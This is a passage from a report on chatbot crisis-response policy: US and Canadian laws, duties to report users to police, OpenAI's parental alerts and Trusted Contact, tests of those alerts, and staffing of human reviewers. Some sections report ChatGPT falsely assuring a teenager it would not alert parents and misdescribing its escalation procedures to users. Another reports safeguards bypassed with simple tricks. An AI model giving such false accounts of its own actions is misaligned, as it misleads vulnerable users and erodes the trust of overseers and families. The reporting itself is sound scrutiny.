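Courts may decide before legislatures do whether AI companies must report users to law enforcement. NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) describes a California lawsuit alleging that OpenAI should have alerted law enforcement to warning signs in a user's conversations. If the claim succeeds, other companies will have good reason to report more, regardless of their own policies.

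### What California and New York require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires anyone offering an "AI companion" to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot must then refer the user to a crisis service such as 988 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

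The original New York bill also covered users who might physically or financially harm others (BillTrack50, 2025), but the enacted section on crisis protocols covers only suicide and self-harm. It therefore requires a companion app to respond when a user says he won't be alive on Sunday, but not when he says his neighbour won't be.

California's governor signed a similar law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator has a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a hotline or text line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. If the operator knows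 a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report will describe the operator's protocols and give the number of crisis referrals its chatbots displayed in the previous calendar year. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

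The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because one user might see a banner 50 times and Anthropic's banner also appears to people writing fiction about suicide. A high number could mean that a chatbot has many users at risk, a very sensitive classifier, or a banner that returns after every message. The number also won't measure how many people contacted a crisis line.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and whether the user or the chatbot raised them, and to have outside auditors check their systems regularly. These requirements would have produced better evidence, but neither is in the final law. The law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it limits their reports to a list of items that doesn't include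 those measurements.

Which chatbots these laws cover is also debatable. California defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.AI, which their makers market as companions. But the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how its maker advertises it. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and people use ChatGPT for much more than that. The wording therefore probably covers ChatGPT, even if some legislators had companion apps in mind.

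A company could comply with the crisis provisions of both laws without employing any human reviewers. The laws require a referral, which most of the large companies already offered by early 2026. They will matter more for companion apps, which rarely gave referrals in Liao and colleagues' tests. In January 2026, New York legislators proposed a further bill that would prohibit chatbot features considered unsafe for minors (New York State Senate, 2026).

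### What Canada's bill would change

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would regulate large social networks and chatbots. Its chatbot rules cover threats to others, which the California and New York laws do not.

If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service. The service would have to suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human. The chatbot wouldn't have to connect the user or check that anyone answered, so this would be a referral rather than a warm handoff.

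The bill requires an interruption "in order to direct" the user to help, which seems to let the chatbot continue afterwards. But the word "interrupt" could lead a cautious company to end the chat, and Saltz and Leibowicz have doubts about chatbots that stop talking. The bill also doesn't specify which crisis service would suit a user who intends to attack a school.

The bill would have helped Allan Brooks, who reported psychological harm to OpenAI and received tips from its support desk on adjusting ChatGPT's settings. Companies would have to let users report harmful chatbot behavior or the company's failure to respond to a crisis, and confirm receipt of each report. They would also have to provide an identifiable "resource person" to hear users' concerns. These rights would belong to users, so a mother who is worried about her son's conversations but has never used the chatbot might not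 have them.

Each company would have to submit a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would include:

- the criteria and processes, "if any", for deciding whether to notify police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person
- the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each
- the staff and other resources the company devotes to its safety duties
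- how the company sorted and assessed users' reports of harmful behaviour

The public would see most of this, but not the circumstances of the police reports or anything that could prejudice an investigation. OpenAI can leave whatever it chooses out of its first Community Safety Report, whereas a safety plan would have to cover these items. But the items listed in the bill don't include the number of cases that reviewers considered and decided not to report.

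The words "if any" mean a company could tell the regulator that it never contacts the police. The Commission would have to consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner, then publish guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, but the bill wouldn't require companies to follow them. The responsible minister would have to begin a review within three years of the relevant section taking effect and later recommend whether to make reporting compulsory.

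*Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) puts the maximum administrative penalty at 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. The maximum fine for the most serious offences is 5% or $20 million. These percentages are lower than those in the government's previous online harms bill, which lapsed before the 2025 election.

Much of the bill's effect depends on rules that don't exist yet. In his 1 December testimony, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet or the Commission. One is how many users a chatbot must have before the rules apply. He also points out that the definition covers any chatbot that can simulate a lasting human relationship, which would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

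The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December 2026. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Debate has focused mostly on a ban on social media accounts for people under 16, and the chatbot provisions have received less attention.

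Until a law passes, ministers can only ask companies to act. In March, the minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said Sam Altman had told him that the company was already reassessing messages. OpenAI would not comment on the request.

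### Should companies have to report users to police?

British Columbia had asked for a requirement that AI companies report violent content to police, but its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill lacked one, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Premier David Eby has said that OpenAI had a chance to prevent the shooting and that companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

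The case for a duty to report rests on companies' incentives as well as on the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Danielle Giansante argues that a company will tend not to act if it sets its own threshold and faces no penalty for getting it wrong. Reporting a customer costs money and may cause a scandal, while staying silent usually does neither. Giansante compares chatbot companies with banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report some dangerous patients.

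The comparison with banks suggests a compromise. Canadian banks report their suspicions to a financial intelligence agency, which analyses them and passes only some to the police. A similar body, staffed by clinicians and threat assessors, could receive reports from chatbot companies and check them against what schools or doctors already know. Giansante writes that Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone called the police. Such screening would let companies report more cases without involving the police in each one.

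Geist opposes a reporting duty for now. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, written soon after the shooting, he warns that a low threshold for reporting could expose users to police investigations "or worse" and would encourage companies to watch them more closely. He also expects the duty to spread to email and online storage companies, because they hold people's private writing too. He wants companies to first publish their standards for contacting police and how many reports they make each year. If the standards proved too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones.

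Bill C-34 largely follows that sequence, and Geist welcomed this part of the bill. The weakness of his approach is that it could take years, during which companies would set their own thresholds. The review could begin as late as three years after the section takes effect, and the minister would have up to a year after finishing it to present the report. But a government that imposed a duty today would have to choose a threshold without knowing how many people companies would report under each one, because no company has published those figures.

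Some civil-liberties groups object even to the current bill. Hannaford (2026), a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, argues that a chatbot can't detect every dangerous statement without scanning every conversation. The report predicts that people who know their conversations are scanned will avoid sensitive subjects, including history, crime and mental health. It also warns that companies may give police private messages that officers would otherwise need a court order to read.

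The rule on interruptions requires software to check every message, as Nigel Hannaford says, but a chatbot already processes every message to answer it. The greater intrusion comes when the company stores a flag, shows the conversation to an employee or sends it to someone outside. The bill requires companies to direct users to crisis services, but it doesn't require them to send the conversation anywhere. Hannaford's report incorrectly says that companies must refer conversations to those services.

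His point about court orders would be stronger against a law that required companies to search for dangerous users and report them. A company that volunteers information acts on its own judgement, but one that searches because the law compels it to would arguably be searching on behalf of the state. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, already lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

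### Evidence that intervention makes people fall silent

The worry that people will hide suicidal thoughts has some support, mostly from research on patients. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide"*, asked 66 people why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% cited practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation. People with such concerns would presumably also hide these thoughts from a chatbot that might call the police.

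An older experiment suggests that explaining the rules can help. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) played 562 Californian teenagers recordings of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in some versions, promised it with exceptions in others, and didn't mention it in the rest. The share of teenagers willing to return was 72% after the complete promise, 62% after the limited one and 53% when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality.

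The exceptions therefore deterred some teenagers, but saying nothing about confidentiality deterred more. This supports publishing the rules for police reports, whatever the threshold is. However, the teenagers were saying what they would do at an imagined appointment, which is weaker evidence than what people do at a real one. Chatbot users may also start from a different assumption. Many of those angry at OpenAI in 2025 had expected nobody to read their chats, so an honest explanation might reduce their trust.

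Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared American states before and after they adopted laws based on the Tarasoff rule and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped mentioning violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. The estimate is surprisingly large, since few killers are in therapy shortly before they kill, and other differences between the states may account for part of it. It is still a reason to doubt that compulsory reporting necessarily saves lives.

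When users hide a danger from a chatbot, the harm depends on what telling it would have achieved. If a user discloses a planned attack and nobody reads the conversation, the disclosure helps the potential victims only if the chatbot talks him out of it. Suicidal users lose more by staying silent, because a chatbot that knows about the danger can at least keep referring them to help. A duty limited to threats against others would therefore do less damage than one that also covered suicide, provided users understood the difference.

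Police visits can themselves be dangerous. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check that a former boyfriend had requested. Police have reached other people in time, as in Rock Hill, but individual cases can't show which outcome is more common.

Canada's planned review wouldn't settle the matter either. The bill would require the minister to assess how well companies' procedures ensure that dangerous content reaches the police, but not to find out what officers did with the reports or whether users stopped talking about such things.

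## September 2025 to November 2026: alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A parent or friend can check on someone in danger without involving the police. Since September 2025, OpenAI has alerted some parents when their teenager's conversations suggest a serious risk. In May 2026, it began offering adults a similar service called Trusted Contact. Both work only if set up in advance. When outside testers posed as teenagers in crisis, the linked parent accounts rarely received an alert.

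### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the controls on 29 September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. A parent invites a teenager to link their accounts, and the teenager has to accept. OpenAI then checks the parent's identity, which can take several hours. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), an OpenAI representative defended the delay, citing the danger of connecting a teenager to the wrong parent or to "a bad actor".

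Parents who link their account to a teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours and change some of the teenager's settings, but they can't read the conversations, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. If software and trained reviewers both find signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or push notification. The company told Tech Times UK that it had committed to sending these alerts in less than an hour.

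The alerts originally covered self-harm. By August 2026 they also covered violence. OpenAI tells parents when it bans a linked teenager for violent activity, and says these notices are not meant for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. On 18 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* announced a more restricted version of the chatbot and new alerts about eating disorders. The eating disorder alerts started on 10 September.

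OpenAI does not report adults' self-harm to police, but Sam Altman had suggested that it might call the authorities about a suicidal minor whose parents it could not reach. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would share only what "parents or emergency responders" needed to protect a teenager, but it did not specify when it would contact responders. If a teenager has no linked parent, OpenAI has no parent to try first, so under Altman's suggestion it would have to either call the authorities straight away or do nothing.

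### Trusted Contact for adults

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. A user names one adult in the settings, and that person receives an invitation explaining the role. The service starts only if they accept within a week. If they decline, the user can choose someone else. Either of them can end the arrangement later.

ChatGPT warns Daniel that OpenAI may alert his sister. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, though it is unclear whether the team has enough staff to do so. If the reviewers share the concern, his sister gets a short notice by email, text message or in the app. The notice links to advice on difficult conversations and doesn't include anything Daniel wrote. OpenAI admits that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

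The warning gives Daniel a chance to tell his sister himself, much as a 988 counsellor tries to win a caller's cooperation before sending help. It also gives him time to stop the alert. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover what happens if Daniel removes his sister while a reviewer is reading his messages. Cancelling the alert would respect his current wishes, but he chose her as his contact when he was calmer, partly to protect himself in a crisis like this.

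Trusted Contact alerts only one person and covers only self-harm. If Daniel's sister is asleep or on a flight, nobody else receives the alert. If he threatens to harm his neighbour instead of himself, his case goes to the reviewers who handle violence.

### Who has signed up?

A reporter for NPR, the American public radio network, looked for Trusted Contact four months after its launch. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature to her, her editor or several other users they asked. When a colleague who had never used ChatGPT then installed it and created an account, the app asked her to choose a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact.

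When the colleague asked ChatGPT about Trusted Contact, it answered, "Maybe you're thinking of another app". It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted that ChatGPT had the feature. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode, which the colleague was using. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature if a user seems suicidal.

A crisis is a bad time to set up a trusted contact. The user has to find the setting, choose a person and wait for them to accept, and the invitation may prompt questions the user doesn't want to answer. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. The reporter had hoped for something like the emergency contact that people list at a doctor's office.

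The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the set-up and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. Her organisation runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, and members had asked in focus groups for something similar that they could arrange while thinking clearly. Those members had already told others about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone. Many seriously suicidal people believe they are a burden on others, and naming a contact means asking someone to take on more.

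OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no number. In October, the company published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary based on Reuters, mostly gives figures on time spent: teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures are reassuring, but a company can't say how many teenagers its alerts protect without knowing how many have a linked parent.

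Some teenagers with a linked parent will get around the controls. They can open a second account with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in, according to Consumer Reports. They can also disconnect the accounts, though eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* notes that the parent then receives a notice. That notice can be a warning sign, but the parent gets no such notice when a teenager opens a second account.

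A teenager can also register as an adult. OpenAI uses software to estimate users' ages from what they discuss and when they are online, and moves those who appear to be under 18 to the teen version. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested this on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 messages about puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents. The nonprofit's October 2026 assessment, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that ChatGPT sometimes correctly gave the user's age as 13, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

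### Tests of the parental alerts

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) reports an early test by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin. They linked a child's account to a parent's email inbox that they could monitor. They used one AI model to write opening messages in a child's voice, then automatically reworded the messages until ChatGPT gave an inappropriate answer or 15 attempts had failed. People then typed selected messages into the child's account and waited for alerts.

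The messages covered seven kinds of risk. Those about physical harm produced alerts most often, but not reliably. Pornography and some health questions also produced a few, while hate speech, fraud, malware and violations of privacy produced none. Ersoz and colleagues recommend alerts for these other risks too, but OpenAI hadn't promised alerts about fraud or malware, and parents who receive alerts about trivial messages may stop opening them. The inconsistent alerts for physical harm are more worrying. The researchers could not tell whether the missing alerts were due to OpenAI's policy, a high threshold or a problem with email delivery.

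Common Sense Media's test was larger and more realistic. Its Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 messages between July and September 2026, about half before the teen version launched and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which mental health messages called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Testers also opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and played four invented teenagers in crisis. One was Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old whose mother had died. The others were harming themselves or had eating disorders. All four disclosed the danger explicitly from the first few exchanges.

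| Test | What the testers did | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| One account for a 13-year-old, July and August | 990 messages over several weeks, 541 of which called for a crisis resource | Two, which came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| Another account for a 13-year-old, August and September | 450 messages, 251 of which called for a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
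| More than a dozen new accounts, after the launch | Conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour | None |

Tech Times UK led with the figure of two alerts in 450 messages. That figure overstates the problem, because a parent needs to hear about a crisis only once and many of the messages concerned conditions such as psychosis, for which OpenAI had not promised alerts. The September results suggest that the system had become faster. But OpenAI did not repeat either alert as the conversations continued, so a parent who missed the first would not have received a reminder.

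The new accounts are stronger evidence of a problem. OpenAI replied that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). While reviewing a draft of the assessment, the company had told the Youth AI Safety Institute that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it later added this to its help page. The testers checked their records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but none had produced an alert.

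OpenAI's explanation therefore covers only some of the failures. The assessment doesn't give the number of accounts that had passed three hours. If the alerts normally caught half of such conversations, they would fail on all of them by chance about one time in four with two accounts, but only about one time in 64 with six. The delay is also a defect in itself, because a worried parent may link the accounts on the same evening that the teenager is in danger.

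The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts depend more on weeks of accumulated history than on how serious a message is. Relying on repeated signs would reduce false alarms, but it would fail a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and mentions suicide for the first time. The evidence for the Institute's conclusion is thin, however. The new accounts were free, while the account behind the two September-era alerts was paid. That account's first alert came from testing on 28 August, three days after that round began, so it had only days of history unless testers had used it before. A clearer test would link new and old accounts for a full day and then run the same conversation on all of them.

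ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies. It also helped advise OpenAI on the parental controls, so it had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

### What ChatGPT told the teenagers

ChatGPT assured a 16-year-old character on one linked account that it would not contact the parents, even though parental alerts were switched on. It had also misdescribed OpenAI's procedures to NPR's colleague and to Allan Brooks, whom it told that it had escalated his case. The assurance may encourage a frightened teenager to talk, but if an alert then goes out, the teenager learns that the promise was false and may not confide in anyone the next time. ChatGPT could instead tell users that their parents may be alerted. In the experiment with recorded doctor's appointments described earlier, most teenagers were still willing to return after hearing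 that confidentiality had exceptions.

In another conversation, a character described hearing voices and going three days without sleep, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. OpenAI may store its safety flags separately from that memory. If it doesn't, and alerts depend on an account's history, a teenager could erase the evidence by asking ChatGPT to forget it.

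When no alert goes out, the chatbot's reply is the only help the teenager gets. Testers sent the same 201 messages that warranted a crisis resource before and after the launch of the teen version. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and for messages about suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%. The share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, which is an improvement if the adult is safe to talk to.

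ChatGPT also mostly stopped asking questions. Nearly all the earlier replies contained at least one, often about whether the user was in immediate danger, but only 13% of the later replies did. In one test, a teenager wrote that a friend had said goodbye and stopped answering, and ChatGPT did not ask where the friend was. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version did not necessarily cause these changes.

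The Youth AI Safety Institute compares the alerts with those of AI mental health apps made for teenagers. When its testers made the same kind of disclosures to such apps, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. These apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and people choose them for mental health support, so their alerts probably include fewer false alarms. Google's hotline panel and Anthropic's banner are shown only to the user.

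### After the alert arrives

OpenAI's alerts give parents little information. One that testers received began, "We recently detected a prompt from your child", and went on to mention suicide or self-harm. It didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the child had written the message ten minutes earlier or the previous evening, and those call for different responses. OpenAI could add the time without revealing what the child wrote. It could also phone parents, as the mental health apps do, though calls would require more staff.

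Some recipients are dangerous to the user. Amara's father was abusive, and one of the test messages warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The assessment counts the missing alert on her accounts as a failure, but an alert might have made her situation worse. A human reviewer who read the conversation could see the danger and look for another adult, perhaps a teacher, but OpenAI's alerts for teenagers can go only to the linked parent. Teenagers with a violent parent also have good reason to refuse the link, which leaves some of those at greatest risk without alerts. Adults can avoid this problem because they choose their own contact, although a dangerous partner may insist on being chosen.

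Other recipients want to help but are unable to. A friend on another continent may not know the user's address. A parent may ask "Are you all right?" through a bedroom door and accept the answer. The advice linked to the Trusted Contact notice should help with this, and the contact can also call the 988 crisis line, which takes calls from people worried about someone else.

The losses at each stage multiply. Take 1,000 adults in serious danger and suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of them have a trusted contact:

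| Stage | Share who pass it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Have a trusted contact | 5% | 50 |
| Software detects the danger | 80% | 40 |
| A reviewer confirms it in time | 90% | 36 |
| The contact reads the notice in time | 70% | 25 |
| The contact manages to help | 70% | 18 |

Under these assumptions, a perfect classifier would raise the total from 18 people to 22. Doubling the number of users who have a contact would raise the total to 35. Asking every new user to name a contact would therefore probably help more people than better detection, at least until most users had one. The same arithmetic applies to teenagers, but a company can't raise their enrolment by asking alone, because both the parent and the teenager have to agree.

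### Safety Not Found

A second group reported similar failures in November. In *Safety Not Found*, 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated child users were harmful, rising to 82% when testers used simple tricks to get past its safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). In one case the chatbot wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. ChatGPT failed to alert parents "in almost all cases".

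The article names the publisher as the Center for Countering Digital Harm. This is almost certainly a mistake for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, because the article describes an earlier report, *Fake Friend*, as the publisher's own research, and the nonprofit's study *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* lists the nonprofit as the publisher of *Fake Friend*. The study's title is also relevant to people who try to alert OpenAI themselves, although the study counted reports of harmful content, not of users in danger.

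The 41% figure is hard to reconcile with Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for self-harm. The two groups may have used different messages or defined harm differently. Their findings on the alerts agree, but Newsroom America doesn't report how many accounts there were or how long they had been linked, so OpenAI could raise the same objection about the three-hour delay.

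### Oregon's lawsuit

On 17 November 2026 Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion under the state's consumer protection law. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI requires a parent's consent for users under 18 but often fails to confirm it, and that teenagers can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens. It also alleges that the teen version did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health.

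OpenAI did not immediately respond to OPB. When eight other states sued it in October, the company said it would keep working with experts and building safeguards in addition to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for young users.

Oregon accuses OpenAI mainly of misleading the public, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death. The state's announcement of the suit, *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), describes the company as "lying to parents" about ChatGPT's safety. The exact wording of OpenAI's promises may therefore matter a great deal. The company wrote that parents "may be notified" in "rare cases", and its help page refers to "limited situations", so it can argue that it never promised an alert for every mention of suicide. The three-hour delay is harder to defend, because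 OpenAI added it to the help page only after Common Sense Media's tests. A parent who had linked the accounts earlier could reasonably have assumed that the alerts were already working.

Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. The state's claims about alerts will probably depend on what OpenAI told parents and how the product behaved in tests, so a court may want to know how many test accounts were linked for more than three hours.

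## Who reads the flagged conversations, and how many reviewers would be needed

OpenAI alerts a parent, a trusted contact or the police only after a person has read the conversation. The company says a small team reads these conversations but doesn't give the team's size. A rough calculation suggests that ChatGPT would need more than 100 reviewers if software sent them 1% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning. Covering other languages and providing second opinions at all hours would raise the number to about 300. Reading the conversations of all users who show these signs would take more than 10,000 people.

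### The reviewers

An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, describes the review team as tiny and unable to keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. According to its headline, the team reads the darkest chats too late to help. Sarah, a former reviewer, felt that she "read people's diaries for a living".

OpenAI's job advertisements suggest a more orderly arrangement, in which the Global Safety Response Operations team handles the most urgent cases from all the company's products, 24 hours a day. Analysts in San Francisco rotate through nights, weekends and holidays, according to *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst*. A Singapore post, *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst*, includes every weekend, with a working week such as Saturday to Wednesday. OpenAI has also advertised such posts in London (*Global Safety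 Response Ops Analyst*) and Dublin (*User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*). San Francisco, Dublin and Singapore are roughly eight hours apart, so someone who writes to ChatGPT at three in the morning in California could have a reviewer in Dublin, where it is eleven in the morning.

Both descriptions can be true, because a team can work around the clock on three continents and still have only a few people on duty at any moment.

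The San Francisco post pays $189,000 to $210,000 a year plus equity. OpenAI asks for at least five years' experience in areas such as content moderation, investigations or fraud, and specialist knowledge of at least one of four subjects: policy enforcement and moderation, fraud, risks from developers, or privacy and regulation. The list doesn't include mental health or threat assessment. OpenAI says it brings in specialists for difficult cases of possible violence, but an analyst, who may also be handling scams, first has to recognise that a case is difficult.

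Analysts "handle and resolve" urgent cases and take charge of those that raise difficult questions of policy or law. It is unclear from the advertisement whether an analyst can decide alone to call the police. OpenAI warns applicants about sexual, violent and otherwise disturbing material and offers help with relocation, but doesn't mention counselling or limits on exposure. It may provide both, since job advertisements often leave out benefits. These protections matter to users as well as staff, because a reviewer who has become numb to descriptions of suicide may miss one that differs from the rest.

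OpenAI also uses outsourcing firms for some of its human review. OpenAI's *Operations Enablement Program Manager, User Safety & Risk Operations* advertises a job planning how many staff and outsourced reviewers the company needs, forecasting the workload, improving "queue health", and helping decide when to hire more outsourced reviewers and when to automate. OpenAI describes this as the first dedicated job of its kind in the department. Other managers presumably did some of this planning before, but apparently no one at the company, which has hundreds of millions of users, had worked full-time on matching reviewers to cases. It isn't clear whether outsourced staff read crisis conversations or only handle simpler violations.

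Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, described the company's safety groups in court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* puts their total at about 200 people. Most of the groups he listed train or test models, but some focus on investigations. OpenAI's advertisements place the response team in operations, so the 200 may include few or none of the people who read flagged chats.

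European law may eventually lead to a proper count of reviewers. In 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT for extra duties under the Digital Services Act, including assessing risks to users' physical and mental well-being, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*. The act requires very large platforms, but not search engines, to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and what training and support they receive. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives European user numbers for ChatGPT's search function, so OpenAI may argue that it runs a search engine and doesn't have to publish these figures. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions human moderation of ChatGPT but doesn't give the number of moderators.

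### What else competes for their time

OpenAI's reviewers already handle a large volume of other material. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, or about 4,900 a week, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse material. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said that a human moderator checked any image or video its classifiers had flagged as possible abuse material. If that is still the practice, OpenAI already has people review thousands of cases a week. Reviewing one in a hundred of the users with signs of suicidal planning would mean less than three times as many cases, though a conversation takes longer to judge than an image.

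Reports to the police take more work per case, because each follows an investigation, and they have increased sharply. OpenAI used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Some employees had wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. The old figure provides a rough baseline, which OpenAI's own announcement lacked. The 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026 amount to about 800 a year, more than 25 times the old rate. This increase suggests that the revised threshold greatly changed the company's behaviour, but better detection and the growth of ChatGPT will account for part of it.

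Reports from users seem to have fared worse. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate used the account of an invented 13-year-old in Ireland to send OpenAI 20 reports about harmful replies from ChatGPT. Two weeks later the Center had received one answer, which didn't identify the report it concerned. OpenAI may have read the other 19 without replying, but a parent who reports a child's chats and hears nothing for two weeks can't tell whether anyone is looking into them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says the company will review such reports "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline.

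### Project Lily's readers have a different job

Hundreds of other people read ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe contractors who rate and criticise the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. Their work includes training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. They sometimes see whole conversations, including intimate details that OpenAI's software has failed to remove. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

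These contractors don't see usernames. A contractor who opened Daniel's conversation could mark ChatGPT's reply as too cheerful but could not find his account or alert his sister. They are in much the same position as the Kenyan labellers of 2022, except that they work on real users' conversations.

Project Lily nevertheless weakens one argument for keeping reviewers out of suicidal users' conversations. OpenAI has cited privacy as its reason for not reporting self-harm to the police, and a user might well prefer that nobody read about their despair. But if contractors may read the same conversation to improve the product, the user has already lost some privacy without gaining any protection. OpenAI could give contractors a button that sends a worrying conversation to the response team, whose software would then find the account. This would catch few emergencies, because contractors see only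 a sample and may see it days late, but it would take little effort.

### Comparing OpenAI with social networks

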